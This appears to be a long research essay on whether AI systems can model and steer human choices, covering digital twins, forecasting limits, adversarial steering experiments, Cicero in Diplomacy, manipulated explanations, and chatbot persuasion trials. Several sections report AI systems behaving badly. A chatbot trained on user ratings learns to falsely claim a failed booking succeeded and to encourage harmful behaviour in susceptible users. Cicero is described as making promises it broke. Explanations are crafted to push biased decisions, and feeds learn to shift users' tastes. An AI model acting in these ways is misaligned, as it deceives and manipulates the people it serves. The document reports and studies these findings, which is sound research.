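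The twins did a little better at telling people apart. Their answers had an average correlation of about 0.20 with the people's, against 0.145 with demographic facts alone, so they captured roughly 4% of the variation between people (0.20 squared). They weren't much good at estimating the average answer either, with about the error a researcher would get by asking ten people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar pattern in personality questionnaires: the average error could be low even though most of the models it tested stayed close to a generic person.

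Newer models may explain part of the difference between Park's results and Peng's, and the questions probably explain the rest. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but people who have talked for two hours about family, faith and politics have still revealed a lot about how they will answer other questions on those subjects. Peng's participants responded to new material. Even the 2026 model predicted how people would allocate money no better with the interviews than without them. On present evidence, then, a file on someone helps predict what they will say about familiar subjects far more than what they will do in an unfamiliar situation.

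### Lives

The best-known test of predicting how lives turn out is the Fragile Families Challenge, which predates today's language models. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They gave 160 teams thousands of facts about 4,242 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades, eviction and a parent's layoff. They scored the predictions by *R*², which is 0 for predicting the average for everybody and 1 for perfect prediction. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, only slightly better than a simple regression with four variables.

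Later work has had more data. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Savcisens and colleagues (2024) trained a model called life2vec on Danish records of people's jobs, incomes and illnesses. It predicted whether people aged 35 to 65 would die within the next four years, and was right about 78% of the time in a group where half had died. The task is harder in the general population, where deaths are much rarer. If 2% of 10,000 people died in the period, and the model was right 78% of the time about both the living and the dying, it would flag 156 of the 200 who died and 2,156 who didn't, so 93% of its warnings would be false. Such predictions can still help an insurer price a group, but they are much less useful to a planner that must know whether one particular official will still be in post in four years.

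### World events

Elections, wars and prices depend on many people at once, and AI has come close to the best human forecasters at predicting them. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, on the same questions about future events. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. In the institute's October 2025 results, which adjust for difficulty, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Extrapolating the trend, the institute expected models to match superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. If the trend held, the best AI forecasters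 of late 2026 roughly match the best humans, though this extrapolation is weaker evidence than a measured tie would be.

Even a tie in forecasting accuracy would not give a planner all it needs. A forecast says what will happen, and it can be checked once the outcome is known. A planner has to compare what would happen under different actions, but it sees only the outcome of the action it takes. A lender can estimate the difference by randomly sending different messages to thousands of customers, but nobody can do that with a single election or war.

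### Errors that grow

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially. If a forecast starts with an error *e*₀, and the error is multiplied by *g* at every step, then after *n* steps it is *e*₀ × *g*ⁿ. The forecast remains useful until the error reaches the largest size one can tolerate, *E*, which happens after

*n* = log(*E*/*e*₀) / log *g* steps.

Suppose errors double every day and the forecaster can tolerate an error of 10%. A forecast that starts with an error of 0.1% will last 6.6 days. Each tenfold gain in precision adds 3.3 days, so measuring the starting point a million times more precisely would add less than three weeks. A more intelligent forecaster would face the same limit, because the missing information is about the starting point.

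Nobody has shown that human affairs follow such a neat law, but long plans have a similar weakness even without chaos. If each step in a twenty-step plan has a 95% chance of going as predicted once the earlier ones have, the chance that the whole plan does is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% per step, it is 82%. Judging by the tests above, 95% is optimistic for a step that depends on one person's choice in a new situation.

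In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), the research group AI Impacts builds on the point about chaos. It argues that some things would remain unpredictable to any intelligence, so even a superintelligent system could not carry out plans that depend on predicting them. This is a good argument against a machine that plans the next ten years in advance and then sets events in motion, but a much weaker one against a machine that keeps watching and changes its plan.

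### Steering without long foresight

Most people can balance a broom on its handle in their palm for a while, even though nobody can say which way it will fall. They watch which way it starts to lean and move their hand under it. They only need to predict its motion a fraction of a second ahead, and each movement corrects the error left by the last.

The same kind of correction makes the twenty-step plan more likely to succeed, even if the planner's predictions don't improve. Suppose the planner notices every failed step and can retry it once with the same chance of success. Each step then fails only if both attempts fail, which has probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so the whole plan succeeds 95% of the time.

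Instability can make steering easier, because a system that magnifies small errors also magnifies small pushes. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke turned this into a method in *Controlling Chaos* (1990). A chaotic system never settles, but it keeps passing close to patterns that it would repeat forever if nothing disturbed it. When the system comes near the desired pattern, their method makes a small adjustment to push it closer, and repeats this at every step.

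In a toy model of a fish pond, a keeper can hold a chaotic stock steady for decades without ever forecasting more than one year ahead. Let *x* be this year's stock as a fraction of the most the pond can hold, and let next year's stock be *r* × *x* × (1 − *x*), where *r* is the breeding rate. At *r* = 3.9, the stock varies chaotically from year to year. It would stay constant at about 0.744, but any small departure from that level nearly doubles every year. Suppose the stock is 0.005 above that level. If the keeper does nothing, next year's stock will be 0.0096 below it. If the keeper raises the breeding rate to 3.95 for that year, an increase of 1.3%, next year's stock will be only 0.0002 below it.

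To use this method, the keeper must count the fish every year, know how the stock responds to the breeding rate, and be able to change that rate. In its original form, the method can only hold a system to a pattern it already contains, and the keeper may have to wait a long time for the stock to come close to that pattern. A company that messages millions of customers each week and sees who responds has something like the keeper's advantages, but someone trying to steer a country's politics has far fewer.

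Correction works only if the planner gets a second attempt, and some failures don't allow one. If half of the failures in the twenty-step plan are irreversible, such as a war, a death or a signed contract, the chance of success drops from 95% to 59%. Failures that the planner never observes have the same effect, because it doesn't try again. For example, a clerk may agree to leave the door unlocked and then quietly change his mind. With rare events, the planner has few past cases that show how the system responds, and the occasion may be over by the time it observes the result of its action.

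People can also notice that they are being steered and change how they respond, whereas a pond follows the same equation even when someone is adjusting the breeding rate. A customer who realises that the offer "ending Friday" comes back every Monday stops responding to deadlines, and may warn others. If customers leave gradually and the change shows in its data, the lender's planner can switch to another message. It is much less likely to detect a change in customers who keep clicking as before while they complain to the regulator.

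## Has a machine steered people's choices by planning on a model of them?

Yes, machines have steered people's choices this way in games and short online tasks. In the cleanest early test, the machine could only decide when a square on a screen would pay a cent, yet people came to favour the square its designers had picked.

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built the system in two stages. They first trained a small neural network on records of people doing a task under ordinary conditions, so that it could predict a person's next choice from the choices and rewards so far. They then kept this model fixed and trained a second network, the "adversary", to steer the simulated person towards behaviour the researchers had specified by controlling what that person saw or earned. The adversary needed up to 900,000 training steps in one task,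 too many to run with real people. After this training, the researchers used the adversary on new volunteers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs.

All the simulated runs therefore took place beforehand. When a volunteer played, the first network kept track of that person's choices. The adversary used that network's internal state to estimate how well each possible next move would work over the rest of the session, then made the move with the highest estimate.

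### Two squares with equal rewards

In the first task, volunteers chose between a left and a right square 100 times, and a smiling or sad face showed whether they had won a cent. Before each choice, the adversary set whether each square would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session, so it could not simply make one square pay more often. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the model on 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the square it was steering them toward 70% of the time.

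The adversary did this by timing the rewards. It tended to put them on the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the person was unlikely to look there. In one simulated session, it began by putting rewards on the target several turns in a row. Once the person had settled on that square, the adversary used up the other square's rewards while the person wasn't choosing it, and rewarded the target only now and then, saving some rewards for later. If the person switched to the other square, the adversary rewarded the target more often for a while. Another simulated person tended to try the other square once, find nothing and go straight back. The adversary placed rewards on the other square for the turn just after each such visit.

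The adversary had reached 76.4% against the model. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people behind the model may have differed from the people in the test. They also say that, more generally, a model trained on ordinary play can be wrong about the unusual situations an adversary creates. Because they kept the version of the adversary that did best against the model, some of its success may have come from the model's quirks. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Still, about three quarters of the simulated effect carried over to people (20 of 26.4 percentage points above an even split).

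The adversary also needed a model of the right kind of chooser. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learners, artificial choosers that use a standard formula to update an option's estimated value after each result. It scored 73.4% against Q-learners but only 58.1% against the model of human choice. The adversary trained on the human model scored 55.2% against Q-learners. Even so, the human model was tiny, with ten units in its recurrent layer, the part that carries information from one turn to the next (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*).

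### Causing mistakes and building trust

Another task tested whether the adversary could cause people to make mistakes. On each of 350 turns, volunteers had to press the space bar if they saw a common shape and do nothing if they saw a rare one, which appeared on a tenth of the turns. The adversary controlled only when the rare shape appeared, and it received no information about the volunteer. Volunteers made an average of 11.7 errors when the adversary chose the timing, compared with 9.5 when the timing was random.

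In data from 770 people, failures to hold back had become more common as the task went on, so the adversary put more of the rare shapes near the end. It didn't put them all there, presumably because people would then have had to stay alert for only a short stretch. Because the adversary treated everyone alike, it needed only a model of the average person.

The last task was a trust game. In each of ten rounds, a volunteer received 20 units of money and could hand any amount to the adversary. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the adversary decided how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings equal. Both trained on the same model of human players, built from the choices of 232 people who had received random repayments.

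Even the fair adversary had to change people's behaviour. If a volunteer invests *x* units and gets *y* back, the volunteer ends the round with 20 − *x* + *y* and the adversary with 3*x* − *y*. These amounts are equal when *y* = 2*x* − 10. If the volunteer invests 10 units, the adversary must return 10 of the 30 it receives. If the volunteer invests less than 5, *y* would have to be negative, so no repayment can make the round fair. The fair adversary therefore began with high repayments, which encouraged larger investments, and later returned amounts closer to what fairness required.

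The profit-seeking version also started generously, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned more from its 209 volunteers than either the fair version or random repayments did. The fair version, tested on 155 people, left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than either alternative. Both versions used the same model of people, so, as with the loan adviser, the change in objective changed how the machine treated them.

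### A rule without a model did as well

Beating random repayments is a weak test, and a person could have thought of repaying well at first and nothing at the end. The two-square task allows a harder comparison because it comes from a public contest. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) proposed the contest to test whether mathematical models of choice could shape behaviour better than psychological rules of thumb. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to fix the timing of 25 rewards on each square in advance, so a designer with a good model can search for one that works unusually well. In the paper's simulations, a schedule built on the correct model of the chooser produced 64% target choices, compared with 55% for a simple schedule designed from intuition and 53% for one built on the wrong model.

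Researchers then entered their own algorithms, and the organisers tested them on 3,521 people. The winning algorithm, described in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025), had no fitted model of a person. It was based on the idea that people like regularity. It rewarded every second click on the target square, then every third, and so on, for as long as the participant stayed with that square. Trying the other square broke the pattern. The other square offered rewards mainly on turns when the target square did too, or in the final turns.

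Two versions of this program, tested on 262 people between them, drew 69.8% of choices to the target. This is almost the same as the adversary's 70%, although the two were never tested against each other. The similar results support the finding that timing alone can move people this far. They also mean that training against a model of human choice brought no visible advantage over a good hunch in this task. However, Dezfouli's method can find a successful strategy automatically, and the same procedure can be applied to a different task or goal.

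The contest organisers reached a conclusion more favourable to models. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) describes the comparison between the two approaches, and Loewenstein (2025) reported in a talk that designing with models had been the most effective method. The conclusions probably differ because the contest had two tracks. The advantage of models seems to come from the track in which the timing of the rewards was fixed in advance. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues won the other track, in which a program could respond to each choice. Watching what a person does may have compensated for having no detailed model of that person, much as the keeper in the previous section could control the fish pond without a long forecast.

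### Cicero and the game of Diplomacy

None of these programs could talk, but Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, negotiated with people in English. In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power. They exchange private messages, then secretly submit moves that all take effect at once. Players need allies to make progress, but nothing forces them to keep their promises.

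*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how the program worked. On each turn, Cicero used a model trained on human games to predict every player's moves from the board and the conversation so far. It then adjusted those predictions toward moves that served each player better, while keeping them close to how people actually play, and chose its own move in response. This produced an intended move for Cicero and one for the player it was writing to, and a language model wrote messages to fit both.

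Several filters then checked each message before Cicero sent it. In a direct case of steering, one filter recalculated how all the players would probably move after reading the message, and rejected messages that would leave Cicero worse off.

In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its 82 human opponents and ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than once. But that record reflects its tactics as well as its influence on people. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024) reports two dozen more games with people, in which Cicero usually outplayed them but had difficulty with persuasion and deception. When planning, Cicero evaluated a message by its effect on the current turn's moves, without modelling how it would affect relationships over the rest of the game.

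Researchers still dispute whether Cicero deceived people. Its developers trained it to write messages that matched its plans and described it as largely honest. Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues (2024) dispute that description in their survey *AI Deception*. They cite a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. Cicero then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany once England believed it.

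In Cicero's defence, it recalculated its plans constantly, so a promise could match its plan when it was made but not later. That could explain many broken promises. It is less convincing for the promise to England, because the agreement with Germany came first. Whether this defence holds affects whether Cicero should be called honest, but it matters less to whether Cicero steered people, since a true message can also be chosen for its effect.

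### Explanations written to move a decision

Cicero's opponents knew that everyone in the game was trying to influence them, but people who ask an AI system for advice may not expect this. Such systems often explain a recommendation by scoring how much each piece of information contributed to it. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, used a model of human decisions to design these scores.

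The study used four tasks: judging whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant will reoffend, whether a text is politically biased, and whether a text is toxic. For each task, researchers trained a small network on the decisions of 42 to 80 people who had seen an AI recommendation with various explanations. The networks predicted people's decisions correctly 65% to 79% of the time.

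Li and Yin then searched for the explanation that would make the simulated person most likely to give an answer they had chosen. They left the recommendation unchanged and required the sum of the scores to support it. The search started from random numbers and had no access to the AI that had made the recommendation. So the explanation looked like an account of the AI's reasoning, but its content came from a prediction of how the reader would respond.

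In the harmful version, the explanations pushed people toward answers chosen according to group membership, for example that men earned more than $50,000 and women less, or that black defendants would reoffend and white ones would not. Li and Yin compared the new participants' decisions with those of people who saw explanations from two standard methods, SHAP and LIME. They measured unfairness by the gaps between groups in false positives (wrongly answering yes) and false negatives (wrongly answering no).

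The altered explanations widened the false-positive gap in the income and reoffending tasks and the false-negative gap in the political bias task. In the toxicity task, the evidence for a wider false-positive gap was borderline. No task showed a clear increase in both gaps.

In the helpful version, Li and Yin combined people's independent judgments with the AI's recommendation to estimate the best answer, and designed explanations to push people towards that answer. Accuracy rose in three of the four tasks, but not significantly in the toxicity task, where people were already right more than 80% of the time. The study had no comparison group that saw arbitrary scores, so part of the harmful effect could have come from replacing a real explanation with an uninformative one. But that alone would not easily explain why the same method improved accuracy when the researchers gave it a different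 target.

Participants' ratings of the explanations were mostly similar across groups, except that in the toxicity task, people who saw the harmful version trusted the AI less than those who saw LIME explanations. Li and Yin conclude that people generally noticed nothing wrong. The evidence is indirect, because each person saw only one kind of explanation and rated it for qualities such as usefulness and clarity. People who saw an altered explanation had little reason to score it lower, since they had never seen the original.

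### Advice chosen with a simulated listener

A later study, *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026), extends the idea from the wording of advice to the whole consultation. It describes a system that decides whether to ask a person, what version of the AI's advice to show, and how to combine the person's answer with the AI's. For example, the system might display a higher or lower confidence than the AI reported. People are "impressionable" in the sense that their answers depend on how the system presents its advice.

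Their system learns to predict the outcome of each option from records of earlier consultations. It then favours options with a low predicted loss, meaning few errors and little human time spent. In the version they analyse mathematically, it chooses option *a* with a probability proportional to exp(−*τ* × *L*(*a*)), where *L*(*a*) is the predicted loss and a larger *τ* favours low-loss options more strongly.

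Gao and colleagues prove that the system's average loss will exceed that of the best rule in a chosen comparison set by at most

2*ε* + log(*A*)/*τ*,

where *A* is the number of options and *ε* is the largest error in the model's predicted average losses. One *ε* covers the error in predicting the system's own loss, the other covers the error for the rival rule, and the last term is the cost of not always taking the option that looks best. With ten options, *ε* = 0.01 and *τ* = 100, the bound is about 0.043.

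The proof only requires the model's predicted average losses to be close to the real ones for the rules being compared, so the model can be wrong about individual people. However, the records must include every option in every kind of situation, and the guarantee requires far more data if some options are rare. For example, a company that has always shown its AI's true confidence has no records of how its customers respond to inflated confidence.

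The experiments involved no new participants. In the main one, Gao and colleagues took data from an earlier study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, in which people gave an answer, saw an AI's advice and then answered again. They fitted that study's model of human responses to the data and used it to simulate people in two tasks, one about art and one about sarcasm. These are the simulated accuracies when human time costs nothing:

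| Policy | Art | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask the person, with the original advice | 76.8% | 72.2% |
| Always ask the person, with adjusted confidence | 77.6% | 73.3% |
| Use the AI's answer without asking | 77.7% | 77.6% |
| Learned policy (neural network version) | 77.7% | 80.6% |

Adjusting the displayed confidence added only about one percentage point. Most of the remaining gain came from consulting people less often. The learned policy asked them for a second answer in about 4% of art cases and 10% of sarcasm cases. So this experiment is better evidence that a machine can decide when to ask someone than that it can change the person's mind.

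Another experiment used the recorded assessments of 159 radiologists instead of a simulator of their behaviour. The system could rely on the AI alone, the radiologist alone, or a radiologist who had seen the AI's assessment. When the radiologists' time was left out of the calculation, choosing case by case scored about 0.025 higher on a 0-to-1 diagnostic scale than using the best single option throughout. The only choice about presentation was whether to show the AI's assessment, so this experiment didn't test reshaped advice either. Gao and colleagues caution that the simulated results depend on how accurate the simulator is, and that methods like theirs could be used to manipulate people's judgments.

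### Small tasks, low stakes and fixed options

The tests on real people show that a machine can learn a strategy from simulated people and use it to change what real people do. They are much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere. In the two-square task, the machine had only four possible moves on each turn, the person had two, and hundreds of earlier players had faced the same choice. A system advising someone about a divorce or a job offer has no such record, and it could write a practically unlimited number of things. It would need a model that predicts how people respond to new messages, and models of people are weakest at that.

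Low stakes also make people easier to steer. Among participants who faced the regularity program, those who divided their choices fairly evenly won 28 rewards on average, and the others won 24.6. The difference was worth 3.4 cents, which gave participants little reason to become suspicious. With a month's wages at stake, people might keep notes, ask a friend or stop playing.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues call their result a lower bound on what their program could do, because they chose many of its details arbitrarily. That is reasonable for the two-square task but not for decisions outside it. They cite an analysis of nudges, small changes to how a choice is presented, which found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for the tendency to publish only successes. Their own effect was 1.16 standard deviations. The comparison isn't quite fair, because most nudges are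 not adjusted after each of a person's 100 decisions. An app that sets someone's discounts every day comes closer to those conditions, though its users can also shop elsewhere.

The machine's control over rewards may be the hardest condition to reproduce outside the experiment. In the two-square task, the adversary decided every reward, and participants had no other way to learn what a square was worth. An employer's scheduling software or a platform that pays its drivers per trip has some of that control. A chatbot can usually influence people only through what it tells them, which they can check.

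## How much do feeds and chatbots already shape what people believe and do?

A chatbot instructed to persuade can shift people's political opinions by around ten percentage points in about ten minutes of conversation, though most of that shift fades within months. The evidence on feeds, the streams of posts and videos that an algorithm selects for each user, is more mixed. When people take their own problems to a chatbot, signs of serious distortion in what they believe or do appear in well under 1% of conversations. On a popular service, that could still mean tens of thousands of conversations a day.

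Some of this influence is unintended. If developers reward a system for what users do later, changing those users can increase its reward.

### How a feed can gain by changing its users

Suppose a feed scores one point each time a user clicks. With varied content, the user clicks in half the rounds, so the feed scores 50 in 100 rounds. With narrower content, such as increasingly angry videos about one subject, the user clicks only 30% of the time for the first ten rounds. By then the user's tastes have shifted, and the user clicks in 80% of the other 90 rounds. The narrower feed scores 3 + 72 = 75. (The figures are invented.)

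Over the first ten rounds, the varied content gets 5 clicks to the narrower content's 3, and it stays ahead until the 17th round. A system that learns only from the next click is therefore not rewarded for sticking with the narrower content through its poor start, but a system that learns from total clicks is. It can learn to do this without any concept of tastes, by finding that the narrower content gets more clicks in the end.

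Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study algorithms that change the data they will receive later. A feed can do this by changing what its users like. It can also become more accurate by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict, for example with inflammatory content that repels moderates. Such changes can also be good, as when a collision alarm prompts drivers to brake and the crash doesn't happen.

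A system won't necessarily act on an incentive to change its users. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive *present* if changing users would raise the system's score, *revealed* if the system would learn to change them given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if it actually does so. The click example only shows that the incentive is present.

Training a system on immediate results should hide the incentive to shift users' tastes, but this protection can fail. Krueger and colleagues tested population-based training, which trains several copies of a system side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Suppose every copy of a feed learns only from the next click, but one happens to start with narrow content that shifts its users' tastes. After 100 rounds it has 75 clicks and the others have 50, so the method copies it, even though no copy has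 learned to plan beyond the next click.

In one of their tests, a program had to predict two random numbers, and zero was the best guess for both. But guessing above 0.5 for one number made the other less variable in the next round, and so easier to predict. With ordinary training, programs guessed zero, as intended. Adding population-based training could lead them to guess above 0.5, a worse guess that made the next round easier.

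The same training method produced earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests in a simulated news feed. Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that recommendations change interests, so their result shows which training methods exploit this effect but not how strong it is in real readers. They also tried moving each copy between groups of users so that it would not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the small tests but not in the simulated feed.

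Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and separately Micah Carroll and colleagues, also used simulations to study recommenders that learn from long-run engagement. In both studies, the recommender learned to shift its simulated users' preferences. Carroll's group proposed estimating such shifts before deployment and penalising the unwanted ones.

### Experiments on real feeds

Simulations can show that a feed could gain by changing people, but measuring how much its ranking affects them requires experiments on real users. In a large experiment published in *Science* in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first during the 2020 US election campaign. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts, including more political ones. Their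 political knowledge, polarisation and other main attitudes did not change significantly.

This null result makes it less plausible that ranking alone quickly changes what people think about politics. It doesn't rule out slower effects, or effects that appear only when everyone's feed changes at once. The newest-first feed also changed many things at the same time, and some of those changes may have offset each other.

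Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues did find an effect from a narrower change, reported in *Science* in 2025. For ten days of the 2024 campaign, they used a browser extension to show people on X more or fewer posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents. People's feelings about the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. So changing the order of posts can change attitudes a little if it targets the right kind of post. Neither experiment tested whether a platform's own algorithm had learned to change its users because doing so brought more clicks.

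### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

Chatbots can face a similar incentive if developers train them on users' ratings, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot to give more replies like those rated well and fewer like those rated badly.

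In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a poor rating if told about it. With training, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. In another setting, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs or stealing, and gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them to give in. The chatbot began to give such replies, although it started as a safety-trained model that almost never did.

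Most real people would not reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and went on giving the others appropriate advice. Treating the two groups differently earns the highest ratings, because only the 2% approve of being encouraged. The chatbot told the groups apart using background details in the conversation. In the main version, these details implied that a susceptible user was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held with other differences between the groups.

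The chatbot meets the definition of steering because training shaped its replies by their effect on users. The training included no instruction to look for vulnerable people, and the chatbot did not need to simulate anyone's future.

The obvious safeguards worked poorly. Adding examples of safe behaviour, which made up as much as three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful encouragement but improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about the ticket, but it then more often talked users out of booking, which is harder to detect. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot scored the same on public tests for flattery and toxicity as before training.

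Williams and colleagues used simulated users and chose settings in which they expected bad behaviour to be rewarded. They concede that one setting, in which the user tries something harmful and enjoys it, is unrealistic. The study therefore shows what training on ratings can produce when some users reward harm, but not how often real users reward it.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) later studied more than 500,000 conversations that real users of Anthropic's Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They used a language model to identify conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort what users believed, valued or did. These received a higher share of thumbs up than conversations overall. Ratings were also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice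 against their own values, which they often regretted.

This supports the assumption behind the simulations, at least for some users. People can approve of a misleading conversation because they don't realize it misled them. But each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

Developers often train a preference model to predict which reply people would prefer, then use its predictions as the reward. They don't usually train chatbots directly on raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model with 360 invented conversations designed to draw out harmful answers. Picking the reply it rated highest, from up to 32 candidates, didn't much change how often replies were harmful. The model had also learned to favor honest and harmless replies, which may have offset the incentive in the ratings, but it didn't reliably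 steer the chatbot away from harmful ones.

### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

Chatbots can also be used specifically to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest set of trials. In these trials, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models that tried to win them over to a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

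The average version of the chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points compared with a control group. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The models were most persuasive when told to focus on facts and evidence. That instruction moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling them to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than the basic instruction. Across instructions, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

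Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but for a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to focus on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because telling a model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive. The errors look more like a side effect of making so many claims.

One method in these trials resembles the planners described earlier. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's view. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of two open Llama models. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model. The commercial models gained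 only 0.6 points on average, possibly because their drafts were too similar for choosing among them to help much.

In these conversations, a machine chose its words by their predicted effect on a real listener, and opinions moved further as a result. The listeners were discussing real political questions in open conversation, unlike the players in the two-square task. But the method only scored each draft, without simulating what the listener would say next or planning a series of replies.

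### Chatbots against expert persuaders

A ten-point shift means more if good human persuaders can't match it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. The table gives the results on political opinions, measured against a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

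| Persuader | Number of persuaders | Shift in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | about 13 |

The people had strong reasons to try, since the best performers in most groups won prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. Among listeners who began by opposing a position, 48% came to support it after talking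 with AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with the human groups.

Much of the AI's lead came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

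The last experiment tested whether AI could change people's actions as well as their stated views. Listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Some first talked with Claude Opus 4.6, others with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. Compared with the control group, people gave 21.3 pence more after talking with the AI and 6.6 pence more after talking with a canvasser. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave were more generous. The money was real, but people might be much harder to influence when deciding about a month's rent than about 20 pence from an unexpected pound.

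The effects on opinion mostly faded. In September 2026, the researchers asked people about the same issues again, five to ten months after most of the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, people who had talked with the AI did not give detectably more from a new £1 bonus. So a single conversation is a poor way to change someone's mind for good, but these trials can't show what weekly conversations would do.

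The experiments also made persuasion easier than it usually is. The listeners were paid volunteers who agreed to discuss an issue for several minutes, and the researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a person or a machine. The political conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and most people don't voluntarily argue about policy with a chatbot for that long. All the persuaders were strangers communicating by text, with copying and pasting disabled. A friend, a trusted doctor or a canvasser on the doorstep may be more persuasive.

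### Does it help to know the person?

Knowing more about the listener made AI only slightly more persuasive in the 2025 political trials, although it should help if AI can steer people by simulating them. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the listener's initial opinion and the reasons behind it. They trained others on data that also included facts such as age, gender and party. They also built a personalised version of the system that picked the most promising of several drafts. Across these methods, tailoring added an average of 0.43 percentage points, and no method in any trial added more than one point.

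One explanation is that models of individuals are still weak. The digital twins described earlier captured little of how people differ. An argument tailored to a wrong guess about someone can be less persuasive than a good general argument.

The general argument may also work nearly as well as a tailored one for everyone. In the 2026 trials, AI's lead held across nearly all the groups of listeners compared. In 71% of the human-led conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or attentive listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

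Conversation might also make prior information about the listener less useful. If someone objects that a policy costs too much, the chatbot can address that objection next. This could partly explain why conversations persuade better than fixed messages, although a nine-minute conversation also contains more arguments than a 200-word message.

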